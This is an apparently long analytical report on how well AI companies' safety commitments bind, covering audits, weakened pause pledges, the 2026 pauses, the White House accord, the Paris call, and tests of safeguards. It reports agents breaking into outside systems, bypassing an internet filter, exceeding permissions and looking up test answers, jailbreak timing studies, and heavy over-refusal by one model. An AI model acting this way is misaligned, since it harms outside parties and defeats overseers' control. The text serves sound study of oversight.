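Frameworks also change quickly. Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025. Anthropic replaced it in February 2026, and METR's *Published company policies* lists five later versions, up to 3.4. The policy that scored highest in the study is therefore no longer in force.

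### Grading conduct as well as documents

The Summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, which covers more than promises, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute's staff gathered company documents, news reports and safety test results, and sent each company a 35-question survey, which five answered. Seven outside reviewers then gave letter grades in the domains they knew about, with no fixed weights for the indicators. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain grades to get each company's overall grade.

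Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The domain closest to reliability is "current harms", which includes models' results on safety benchmarks from four sources. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai each received a C− in this domain and Meta received a D−, although of the three only Meta had a published framework. This is some evidence that a company with a published framework can still do worse in practice than companies without one.

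However, the domain grade covers more than how often models fail. It also covers user privacy, watermarks, the handling of serious incidents and military contracts, and one reviewer criticised Meta over children's safety on its services. A company that sold its models to an army could get a lower grade even if the models were just as reliable as before. The Future of Life Institute describes the benchmark results as a floor, because they leave out many harms that are hard to measure.

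The reviewers also criticised how companies test their models. No company had run a controlled trial to measure whether its flagship model makes people better at causing harm, and almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. Several companies lost credit for weakening earlier promises to pause development.

The institute campaigns on AI risk, so it is not a neutral observer. One of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to ban the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. Another is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, heads Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation.

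The Future of Life Institute leaves the grading to its panel of reviewers, which limits its own influence over the results. It publishes the evidence the reviewers saw but keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether the reviewers broadly agreed or one severe reviewer lowered a company's grade.

The institute's priorities probably affect the level of the grades more than the order at the top. No company scored above a D+ in "existential safety", one of the six domains, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Without this domain, Anthropic's overall grade would rise from a C+ to a B−, but the company would still come first because it led five of the six domains.

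### What silence means

An audit of published information can miss promises that a company fulfills without saying so publicly. This risk is serious for the White House commitments because only one of the eight, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish information about their conduct.

Silence is stronger evidence that a company doesn't follow a practice when the practice is one that companies usually announce. Suppose half of all companies follow a practice, and none of the others claims to. If nine in ten of those that follow it announce it, a silent company has about a 9% chance of following it. If only two in ten announce it, the chance is about 44%.

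Rewards for reporting weaknesses are like the first case, because they work only if outsiders know about them. Eight of the 16 signatories scored 0 on this commitment, and probably few of them were running generous schemes in secret. Security for model weights is closer to the second case, since describing the defences in detail could help a thief. So although the average for weight security (17%) is lower than the average for outside reporting (34%), it is much weaker evidence of neglect.

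OpenAI's score of 0 for empowering its trust and safety team also looks like a gap in disclosure. The company regularly reports on malicious users it has stopped, as the Future of Life Institute notes, so its staff presumably have the authority to do so.

Companies can also raise their scores by writing more. Wang and colleagues praise a web page where Anthropic lists its voluntary commitments and matches them to its actions. Such pages make companies easier to hold to account, but a company could publish one without changing anything else it does. If its score rose the following year, auditors could not tell whether its conduct had improved or only its documentation. Auditors also usually cannot check whether the documents are true. The Future of Life Institute says it has to assume official reports are truthful.

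The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford University first published in October 2023, avoids part of this problem because it measures disclosure itself. If a company discloses nothing about its training data, a zero for transparency on that subject is correct. The index scores developers on 100 indicators, which cover what went into a model (such as data and computing power), the model's capabilities and risks, and how people obtain and use it.

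Rishi Bommasani worked on both projects, and Wang and colleagues modelled their scoring on the 2023 edition of the transparency index. But they used the method to judge whether companies had kept promises, which also requires assuming that a company would disclose what it does. The index doesn't require that assumption, but it is a weaker guide to reliability, because a developer could earn a high score by disclosing in full that its model often fails.

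### How weights change the ranking

Wang and colleagues gave all 30 indicators equal weight. They had divided the commitment on public reports into seven indicators and the one on outside reporting of weaknesses into two, so the first counted three and a half times as much as the second. If the eight commitments counted equally instead, the average score would fall from 53% to 49%, and Microsoft (74%) would overtake Google (72%).

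The White House did not say which commitments mattered most, so either choice is defensible. Stelling and colleagues weighted each criterion by how important they judged it to be, while the Future of Life Institute let its reviewers decide the weighting. None of these audits weighted a practice by how many failures it prevents. That would be the natural weighting for an audit of reliability, but it requires evidence from tests and incidents that company documents rarely contain.

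### Where the audits agree

Despite these differences, the audits put companies in a similar order:

| Company | White House commitments | Safety framework | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | not graded |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | not graded |
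| Cohere | 43% | 8% | not graded |
| xAI | did not sign | 16% | F |

Anthropic and OpenAI take the first two places in every column. For the eight companies scored in both of the first two columns, the correlation between the rankings is about 0.86, where 1 would mean an identical order. The audits differ most on Meta, which finished one point ahead of Google DeepMind on its framework but behind it in the other two audits. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta described threats and monitoring more explicitly, while Google DeepMind more often used wording that left its options open. The other audits also gave credit for work outside the framework, such as published research and reports on models.

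The agreement is less impressive because the audits were not independent. All three used documents that the companies wrote, and a large company can produce more of them, which is partly why Stelling and colleagues studied only frameworks. The Future of Life Institute also took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence, though its reviewers did their own grading. The shared ranking is good evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI disclose more than Cohere or xAI, but weaker evidence that their models fail less often.

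The scores cannot be compared across columns, so OpenAI's 83% in one audit and 33% in another do not show that it became less careful. Wang and colleagues gave a company a point if there was public evidence that it had taken a promised step. Stelling and colleagues gave full marks only for a written commitment that met the highest standard they could envisage. The Future of Life Institute's letter grades average expert opinions about documents, conduct and plans. The audits also looked at different moments, and some of the companies changed their policies in between.

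### No comparison group

Readers cannot tell from even a perfect score what a company would have done without its promise. Wang and colleagues scored each signatory once, more than a year after most had signed. They had no scores from before July 2023 and did not score any company that had refused to sign. Stelling and colleagues graded only companies that had published a framework.

The Future of Life Institute's repeated editions allow some comparison over time. Between December 2025 and July 2026, Meta's grade rose from D to D+, while OpenAI's fell from C+ to C and xAI's from D to F. But the institute added two indicators and a new reviewer between those editions, so a small change in a grade may not reflect a change in the company. In any case, nearly all the companies had made their commitments before the first edition came out in November 2024.

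The index includes two companies, Alibaba and DeepSeek, that had not signed the Seoul commitments. Alibaba Cloud scored 0.87 on a scale where an A is 4, higher than two companies that had signed, xAI (0.65) and Mistral (0.33). The Seoul commitments are one of the 37 indicators, which if anything should have favoured the signatories. Two companies are far too few to estimate the effect of signing, and Chinese regulation also shapes what Alibaba does and discloses.

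## Commitments weakened, renewed and acted on

A company needs little more than staff time to publish a safety framework, but it can lose months of work and its lead over a rival by stopping a training run. A company's behavior when its own rules require it to stop is therefore better evidence of whether the rules bind than anything in the documents. By the middle of 2026, four leading developers had loosened the wording on when they would stop. That August and September, two of the four stopped some of their work anyway.

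### How the pause pledges changed

Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In it, the company promised to pause the training of more powerful models whenever its safeguards fell behind their abilities. In the second version, Anthropic qualified this promise, saying it might lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a danger threshold without comparable ones.

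Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, went further. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that month that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and that it would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. The new version relies more on published safety goals, which Anthropic calls Frontier Safety Roadmaps, and on Risk Reports.

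Suppose Anthropic is training a model for which it has no adequate safeguards, and a rival is a few weeks behind. Anthropic should stop under the 2023 wording, but under the 2026 wording it can continue if it considers a few weeks too small a lead. Anthropic justified the change by arguing that if one careful company stops alone, the least careful companies set the pace of development, and the world may end up less safe.

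The other three companies had already tied their safeguards to what competitors do. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that some safeguards protect society only if all the relevant developers use them, and that whether it adopted them might depend on whether others did.

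Meta's framework of February 2025 defined the most serious risk level to include only models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. This covers only the risk that Meta's model adds to what attackers can already do. If a rival's product already gave attackers the same help, Meta's model might not reach the threshold.

Han and colleagues' racing model supports these companies' argument, because a careful team also loses to a careless one there. But pledges in that model work by slowing down teams that break them. Under the competitor clauses, nobody slows down a careless developer, and a single one can release all the others from their promises.

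Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause near danger thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts" and said it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Several of them share the institute's worries about catastrophic risk, but that matters less for this finding than for a letter grade, because anyone can compare the old wording with the new.

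Bad faith is harder to establish. The charge would be stronger if a company knew, when it rewrote a rule, that its next model would break the old one, but only internal test results and drafts could show that. The Seoul commitments also left room for changes that a company explains publicly. Even so, a clause that lets a company continue without adequate safeguards is hard to reconcile with its promise in those commitments not to develop a model whose risks it cannot contain.

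California's SB 53 may also have encouraged looser wording. Since January 2026, it has required large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. A company that breaks a promise in its framework now risks legal consequences as well as embarrassment, so it has more reason to remove promises it might not keep.

### The pauses of August and September

OpenAI's pauses began after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation in July. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, Reuters reported. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls. On 18 August, it announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that prepares its latest models for release. Its largest planned such run stayed on hold until 28 August,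 according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

A second pause followed in September. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run had bypassed a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run. It then said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and their use with tools, until it was confident additional safeguards were in place. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer.

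On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions.

Business Standard reports that Anthropic's models had also reached other organisations' systems during tests. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks.

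A prior commitment best explains OpenAI's first step. Its framework requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, and OpenAI referred to that level when it held back work on Astra. But it held back the work less than three weeks after discovering that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, and a company with no framework might have done the same. Anthropic's pause is even harder to attribute to a written promise, because Anthropic had loosened that promise six months earlier.

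The timing of every pause fits the incidents, and what the companies stopped partly fits them too. Anthropic halted cyber evaluations, during which its models had reached outside systems. OpenAI's September pause covered work in which models use tools, as the agent in the training run had done.

Fear of lawsuits would produce the same timing. Once a company knows that its agents have broken into someone else's computers, it will struggle to persuade a court that a second break-in was unforeseeable. If it kept training its agents the same way, a negligence claim against it would be easier to win.

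Of the four decisions, the one about GPT-6.1 Astra is the most plausibly explained by commercial interest. A business that gives an agent access to its files and accounts does not want one that exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI may have concluded that the model was not fit to sell. OpenAI defines its thresholds mainly by what a model can do, so a model can overstep its permissions without crossing a threshold. Still, this may have been the most expensive of the four decisions, because a product on sale brings in revenue, which a two-week pause only delays.

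Members of Responsible Care had fewer accidents but did not pollute less, which is a reason for some caution about all four decisions. An agent that escapes from a test is more like an accident than like pollution, because it embarrasses its developer, exposes the company to claims and could damage the company's own systems. The pauses are therefore weak evidence that a company would stop if only other people were in danger.

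Internal records could help distinguish between the explanations. If a framework led to the decision, the minutes should cite a clause and a test result, preferably one from before the incident. Letters from lawyers and insurers would suggest that legal exposure influenced the decision, though companies can usually keep legal advice confidential. Launch plans and sales forecasts would show how much the delay cost. For instance, if OpenAI had already postponed GPT-6.1 Astra for lack of computing power, shelving it on safety grounds would have cost very little.

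The conditions for restarting would be just as useful, because a company following a rule can state which test a model must pass before work resumes, while a company waiting for bad publicity to fade needs no such test. The rule also has to be clear enough for outsiders to apply. Critics disagreed with OpenAI about what its framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026.

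The best evidence that a promise binds a company would be a pause with no incident before it. The company would find in a private test that a model had crossed a threshold, and would stop because its framework required it to. The GPT-6.1 Astra case comes closest, because the fault appeared in internal tests, but OpenAI was already dealing with a series of public failures.

### The White House accord

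On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. All of these companies except xAI had also signed the 2023 commitments. The accord is one page long and describes four layers of controls and audits, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes in full. On 3 December the companies met members of the administration's AI task force and agreed some dates, which CNA (2026) reported from a White House statement:

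| Layer | What the accord describes | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that models do not hack into systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
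| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the controls and receive reports from the teams and auditors | "Aim to" have the committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

"Alignment" here means whether a model pursues the goals its developer intends.

The accord sets no penalty for a company that ignores it, and its wording is cautious. It introduces the four layers with "we believe each company should implement", and uses "will" only for the companies' promise to meet regularly to establish standards. One critic, who had worked at CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investment in American companies for security risks, objects to this wording in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. By law, the agreements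 that CFIUS negotiates must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The critic argues that a government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should", because nobody can show that a company has broken a promise in those terms.

This criticism is mostly right, but it overlooks a sentence near the end of the accord, where the signatories write that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not the law requires it. A company that never hired an auditor could not easily claim to have kept its word. A company with weak controls could defend itself more easily, because the accord calls for "robust" controls without saying how to measure robustness.

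The 2023 text is more precise than the accord about what companies should test and publish. It includes self-replication, bias and radiological weapons among the risks, while the accord mentions none of them. It also covers the security of model weights, rewards for outsiders who find weaknesses, and public reports. None of the four layers requires a company to publish anything.

Unlike the 2023 commitments, the accord specifies who should check a company's work: an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee. It covers training as well as deployment. However, each company chooses its own auditor, and the auditor's reports go to the company's board. Business Standard notes that the accord neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a single testing method.

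Someone who audited the accord the way Wang and colleagues audited the 2023 text could ask whether each company has a team, an auditor and a committee, but might never learn what that company's auditor found. Neither the accord nor the 2023 text sets a point at which a company must stop training a model or withhold it, so both are weaker in that respect than the Seoul commitments.

### Deadlines for the accord

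The task force had formally adopted its charter in October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The December dates in the accord make a breach easier to detect. On 1 January 2027, a reporter can ask each company for the name of its auditor, and a company without one will have to admit it or refuse to answer. The penalty is still mostly embarrassment, although a company that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor could face a deception case under consumer protection law.

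Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's judgement that the meeting "adds heft" to the agreement, though the order of the deadlines limits how much it adds. The companies must hire their auditors by the end of December but do not need minimum standards until the end of January, so an auditor who started at once might have no agreed standard to audit against. The board committees are supposed to review compliance by the same day the standards are due, so a committee that met on time might be reviewing plans, with no record yet of how well the controls worked.

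The companies also left open what their controls must cover. The White House statement refers to monitoring models' alignment around "critical areas", but the companies and the task force had not yet fully defined these areas, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese news report on the meeting. Until they do, two companies could both meet the January deadline with standards that cover different failures.

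Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive and a signatory, defended the accord as "a significant positive step" that should give people more confidence in the technology (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is a more independent supporter. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), he calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but adds that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

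Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". The critic from CFIUS similarly argues that the accord does nothing to change the companies' commercial reasons for pushing frontier capabilities further.

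The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law. This could matter more than the current wording, because a legislature would by then have a year or two of experience with auditors and board committees to draw on. But it would learn little from audits that the companies did not share.

### The Paris call

Six weeks after the American accord, on 9 November 2026, President Macron of France hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Governments and companies signed the same text, which commits developers to more than the accord does in some respects but has broad qualifications.

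Developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to install mechanisms that can shut down a model's operations, including during training and internal use. A mechanism that worked quickly enough might have limited the summer's incidents, which happened inside companies' own tests. But the promise covers only operations the developer controls. A company that has published a model's weights cannot switch off the copies other people have downloaded. Users can also remove the safeguards from such models, as the signatories acknowledge.

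The promise on outside testing is much looser. In Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers agree to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in a way that is "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already allowed outside evaluators a week with each model could probably keep doing that.

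Some of the joint promises would help outsiders measure reliability if the signatories kept them. They agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could include red-teaming protocols and the results of stress tests. The results could begin to provide the comparable figures on AI companies that are now lacking. The signatories also recognise the value of sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents and failures to control AI systems. But the declaration sets no date for any of this and no penalty for failing to do it.

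It also commits signatories to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise. That promise could be strong where standards are demanding and an authority can enforce them, but it would add almost nothing where neither is true.

The published versions of the Paris Call differ slightly. The French text (Élysée, *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, 2026) and the Dutch text both name verification among the areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian version (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026) leaves the word out of that passage.

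The Canadian and Dutch lists of signatories also differ. The Canadian list has six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The Dutch list adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits Sakana AI. The declaration remained open to new endorsements, which may explain the extra countries. Four civil society organisations also signed, including SaferAI, the nonprofit that graded companies' safety frameworks.

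Neither the United States nor China signed the Paris call, although the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Google and Meta did not sign either. Of the six companies in the White House accord, only Anthropic and OpenAI signed, so the other four made no new promise about shutdown mechanisms. This gap matters because a developer that has signed can still invoke the competitor clauses by citing a careless rival that has not.

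*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the declaration is too weak, and notes that the signatories agreed no shared limits on risk. BetaKit, a Canadian technology publication, questions how effective the commitments can be without the two countries that lead AI development, and finds it unclear how anyone will enforce them. The signatories' records also give some reason for doubt. Five months before it signed in Paris, Mistral still had not published the safety framework it promised at Seoul.

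## Controlled tests of models and their safeguards

Testing models provides the most direct evidence about their reliability, because a company can keep all its commitments and still sell a model that fails. In a controlled test, researchers choose the inputs, give them to several models under the same conditions and count the failures.

Tests of safeguards usually report either the attacks' success rate or the time it takes to break the safeguards. The success rate is the share of attacks that get a model to do what its developer has forbidden. It is easy to compute, but it depends on which attacks the testers try. A model may block 99% of last year's jailbreaks and fail against a new one. The rate also understates what a persistent attacker can do. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of working, someone who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

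Testers can instead measure how long an expert takes to find a working jailbreak, which accounts for persistence. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the UK's AI Security Institute, calls this a "pretty rough metric". It depends on the expert's skill. Attackers also improve, so if a jailbreak took five hours to find last year and still takes five hours now, the safeguard has probably become stronger.

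### Ten minutes and seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, measures safeguards by how long experts take to get past them. The Institute's staff pose as attackers and look for a universal jailbreak that makes a model answer forbidden questions almost as accurately as a similar model with no safeguards. They have found one in every system they tested.

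The time they needed varied widely:

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems released six months apart, both tested on biological misuse | 10 minutes (earlier system) | over 7 hours (later system) |
| Recent systems from different companies | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours |
| One system, tested on different kinds of request | about 10 minutes (other harmful requests) | about 5 hours (biological misuse) |

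The 40-fold improvement comes from the first row. A publicly known attack worked on the earlier system, while the later one required a new attack. The other figures are Davies's approximations.

Safeguards can improve this much and still be breakable. They improve when fewer people can get through or when getting through takes more effort, but so far the best attackers have always succeeded eventually. The later system would stop someone who can only copy a published attack, but not an expert with a free day. That expert could also publish the new jailbreak, and other people might then need only minutes to get through. The seven hours therefore help most when the developer finds and fixes jailbreaks quickly, which the Institute says several companies now put more effort into.

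The 40-fold figure comes from tests of two systems on biological misuse, one of the most heavily guarded areas. The UK AI Security Institute saw much less progress in other areas, and models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak. It also saw less progress on open-weight models, which users can download and strip of their safeguards. Time to jailbreak also doesn't measure danger directly, because a model may give a forbidden answer that is wrong or too hard for a novice to use.

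The Institute does not name the companies in these comparisons, so customers cannot use the results to choose a safer product. OpenAI did name the models when it tested Anthropic's Claude models against its own in 2025, but it had an interest in the outcome because Anthropic is a competitor. It found that Claude resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, although in one scenario Claude matched o3 once OpenAI allowed for errors by the automatic grader.

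The Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions on OpenAI's hallucination tests. A model that often refuses will make fewer false statements but leave more customers without an answer. If a test counts only one of these failures, a developer can improve its score by increasing the other.

### Whether models follow their developers' rules

Some developers publish a model specification, or "spec", which describes how they intend their models to behave. Testers can use a spec to hold a company's models to a standard the company chose itself. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested models against documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to write 2,360 prompts covering each rule, then had each company's own model judge whether its answers complied, so a company cannot attribute a failure to bias in a competitor's model.

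Anthropic's models complied 81.6% of the time, OpenAI's 75.9% and Google's 64%. Google's score may be unfair because the rules came from Sparrow, an older research chatbot. Chan notes in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that it is unclear whether those rules still apply to Google DeepMind's models. Ahmed and colleagues also selected prompts to draw out both good and bad answers, so the scores don't show how often the models break rules in ordinary conversations.

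The judges also made questionable decisions. One of OpenAI's rules was that models should respond to emergencies with disclaimers and generic advice. The judges marked several models as non-compliant for explaining how to perform CPR, which could have saved the person's life. Ahmed and colleagues blame both the wording of the rule and the judges' narrow reading of it.

OpenAI has since published its own test, *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), which used 596 prompts covering every part of the spec that applies to text. Compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, then fell to 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. The prompts were everyday requests, not attempts to trick the model. GPT-5 Thinking, which scored highest, also graded the answers, including its own. Guo and Wolfe attribute some of the rise to changes in the spec since OpenAI trained the older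 models, though they think the models have also improved.

*BMMS* (Rhodes and Singer, 2026), a workshop paper from the company Confidential Core AI, reports a much worse result for GPT-4o, which failed 70.7% of the strictest rules that applied to it in OpenAI's spec. Two Claude models failed 0% and 9.1% of the strictest rules in Anthropic's.

The two results for GPT-4o may be closer than they look, because a model can comply with most prompts and still fail most rules if a single violation counts as failing a rule. Rhodes and Singer tested each rule with four prompts, from a direct request to an adversarial one. A model with an independent 72% chance of complying with each prompt would break a given rule at least once in four tries 73% of the time.

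The judge in that study was a Claude model, which might have scored other Claude models too generously. When Rhodes and Singer had models from two other companies rescore the answers, the ranking stayed the same, but one model's overall score varied by as much as 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. These tests are therefore better for ranking models than for measuring how often a model fails.

AI agents may do worse than chatbots. *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to*, a forum post from 2026, describes tests of 16 models in scenarios where the developer's usage policy forbade some of the possible actions. All 16 took forbidden actions, at rates ranging from 2% of runs (Anthropic's Opus 4.8) to 79% (xAI's Grok 4.3), and nine did so in most runs. A business therefore cannot assume that an agent will stay within its developer's policy. The results don't show that a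 company broke a promise, because usage policies mainly restrict what customers may do.

### How consistent AI agents are

An agent can also fail when no one is attacking it or asking it to do something forbidden. Rabanser and colleagues tested this with general research tasks and simulated airline customer service, the kind of service that gave Jake Moffatt a wrong answer. They ran each task five times, rephrased the instructions, and made tools fail about a fifth of the time. Where they could, they turned off the setting that deliberately varies a model's answers, but the results still changed from run to run.

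Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives AI agents scores between 0.55 and 0.87 for consistency of outcome. If every task were equally unpredictable for an agent, a score of 0.55 would mean that about one attempt in eight ended differently from the usual result, and a score of 0.87 about one in thirty. The most accurate agent completed 80% of its tasks and scored 0.85. The least accurate completed 17% but scored 0.80, largely because it failed the same tasks every time.

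The agents handled broken tools well but reworded requests less well. Newer models were better at estimating their overall success rate, but on the open-ended research tasks they were no better at identifying which of their answers were wrong. An airline using such a model could learn that about one reply in ten is unreliable, but not which replies to check. In the customer service tests, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

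The tests themselves had faults. Of the 50 original airline tasks, 24 contained errors, so Rabanser and colleagues used the other 26. They also found agents looking up the answers to the research tasks online, and blocked the sites the agents had used.

In *New Paper*, a blog post about an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan consider how their pessimism might be mistaken. If reliability kept rising in a straight line, agents would reach 100% in about three years. The researchers expect progress to slow, however, because going from 99% to 99.9% may be as hard as going from 90% to 99%. They also suggest that a sufficiently accurate agent might not need to fail predictably, but they put the accuracy required for unsupervised, high-stakes work at 99.9% to 99.999%.

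Measures of capability usually set a much lower standard. The AI Security Institute reports that the best models could complete hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time by mid-2025, up from under 5% in late 2023. That is rapid progress, but an employee who failed more than half of these tasks would need constant supervision.

METR, the evaluation organisation that compared safety frameworks, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. METR also calculates an 80% horizon, which is shorter. Which horizon is relevant depends on how often the model's user can tolerate failure. Suppose a model completes half of all hour-long tasks, and its odds of success double whenever the task is half as long. It would succeed 80% of the time (odds of 4 to 1) on 15-minute tasks, and 99% of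 the time (odds of 99 to 1) on tasks of only about 36 seconds.

### No agreed failure rate

The White House and Seoul commitments name no acceptable failure rate, so nobody can say whether 89% compliance with a spec satisfies them. By contrast, Rabanser and colleagues cite an aviation target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

Chan proposes that developers define a target, in numbers or words, for how closely their models should follow their specs. But he warns that the difference between 95% and 98% may mean little, and that pressure to report high scores could lead companies to write vaguer rules or leave out difficult ones.

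A target would also need enough tests to show that a model meets it. If a model passes all *n* independent tests, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. A perfect score on OpenAI's 596 prompts would therefore show only that GPT-5 Thinking failed less than about 0.5% of the time on similar prompts. To demonstrate a rate below 1 in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 prompts with no failures.

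This calculation does not work for jailbreaks, because attackers search for an input that succeeds instead of picking inputs at random. A developer could instead promise that expert testers will need at least a certain number of hours to find a universal jailbreak. The developer would have to specify the testers' skill and access, and the kinds of request covered. Every developer whose systems the Institute has tested would have broken a simpler promise to have no universal jailbreaks.

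### Why the commitments cannot yet take the credit

The 40-fold improvement came after the White House commitments of 2023, and some of the Institute's evidence is consistent with the commitments having helped. Its staff found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097, so ability accounted for about a tenth of the variation). They concluded that safeguards depend mostly on the effort and money companies put into them. A commitment could increase both. Companies also defend best against biological misuse, one of the main subjects of their safety frameworks.

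The same pattern has other explanations. Requests about biological weapons have fewer innocent uses than many other harmful requests, so a company can block them without annoying many customers. The UK government's *AI Security Institute* (2025), a factsheet on the trends report, explains that the Institute also helps companies find and fix weaknesses. Davies's team did so with OpenAI on GPT-5 and with Anthropic on its filters. This help may partly result from the commitments, since the companies had promised to let outsiders test their models.

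To separate these explanations, researchers need to know how much safeguards improved at companies that made no commitments. Rhodes and Singer used a similar comparison to test whether models follow their own developer's spec better than another developer's. Suppose Claude scores ten points higher on Anthropic's spec than on OpenAI's. If models from unrelated companies also score eight points higher on Anthropic's spec, that spec is probably just easier to follow, and only the remaining two points could reflect an advantage specific to Claude. After correcting for this kind of difference, Rhodes and Singer could not distinguish models' advantage on their own developer's spec from zero. A small advantage may still exist, and specs differ from commitments to governments, but the correction shows that raw scores can be misleading.

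### A study that could test the commitments

The same method could compare companies that signed a commitment with companies that did not, before and after the signing. The main outcome would be the expert time needed to find a universal jailbreak. Because these times tend to change by multiples, the researchers would estimate the effect as a ratio:

effect = (signatories' time after ÷ before) / (non-signatories' time after ÷ before)

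For example, if the typical time rose from 10 minutes to 120 for signatories (twelvefold) and from 10 to 40 for the others (fourfold), the estimated effect of the promise would be a threefold increase (12 ÷ 4). Someone who looked only at signatories might credit the promise with the full twelvefold increase.

The estimate would be right only if both groups would have improved at the same rate without the promise. Companies that sign may already be improving faster, so the researchers would need results from several models released before the signing to see whether the groups were improving at similar rates. Companies that did not sign may also copy those that did, which would make the effect look smaller than it was.

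Comparing safeguards within each company would help show whether a promise had an effect. If a promise covers biological misuse but not fraud, it should strengthen safeguards against biological misuse more than safeguards against fraud. Requests about fraud may be harder to block, but that would matter less if the difference in difficulty were the same for signatories and non-signatories. The researchers could also track the consistency of agents, which the commitments do not mention. If signatories improved more than non-signatories, and by the same margin in consistency as in safeguards, better engineering would be a more likely cause than the promise.

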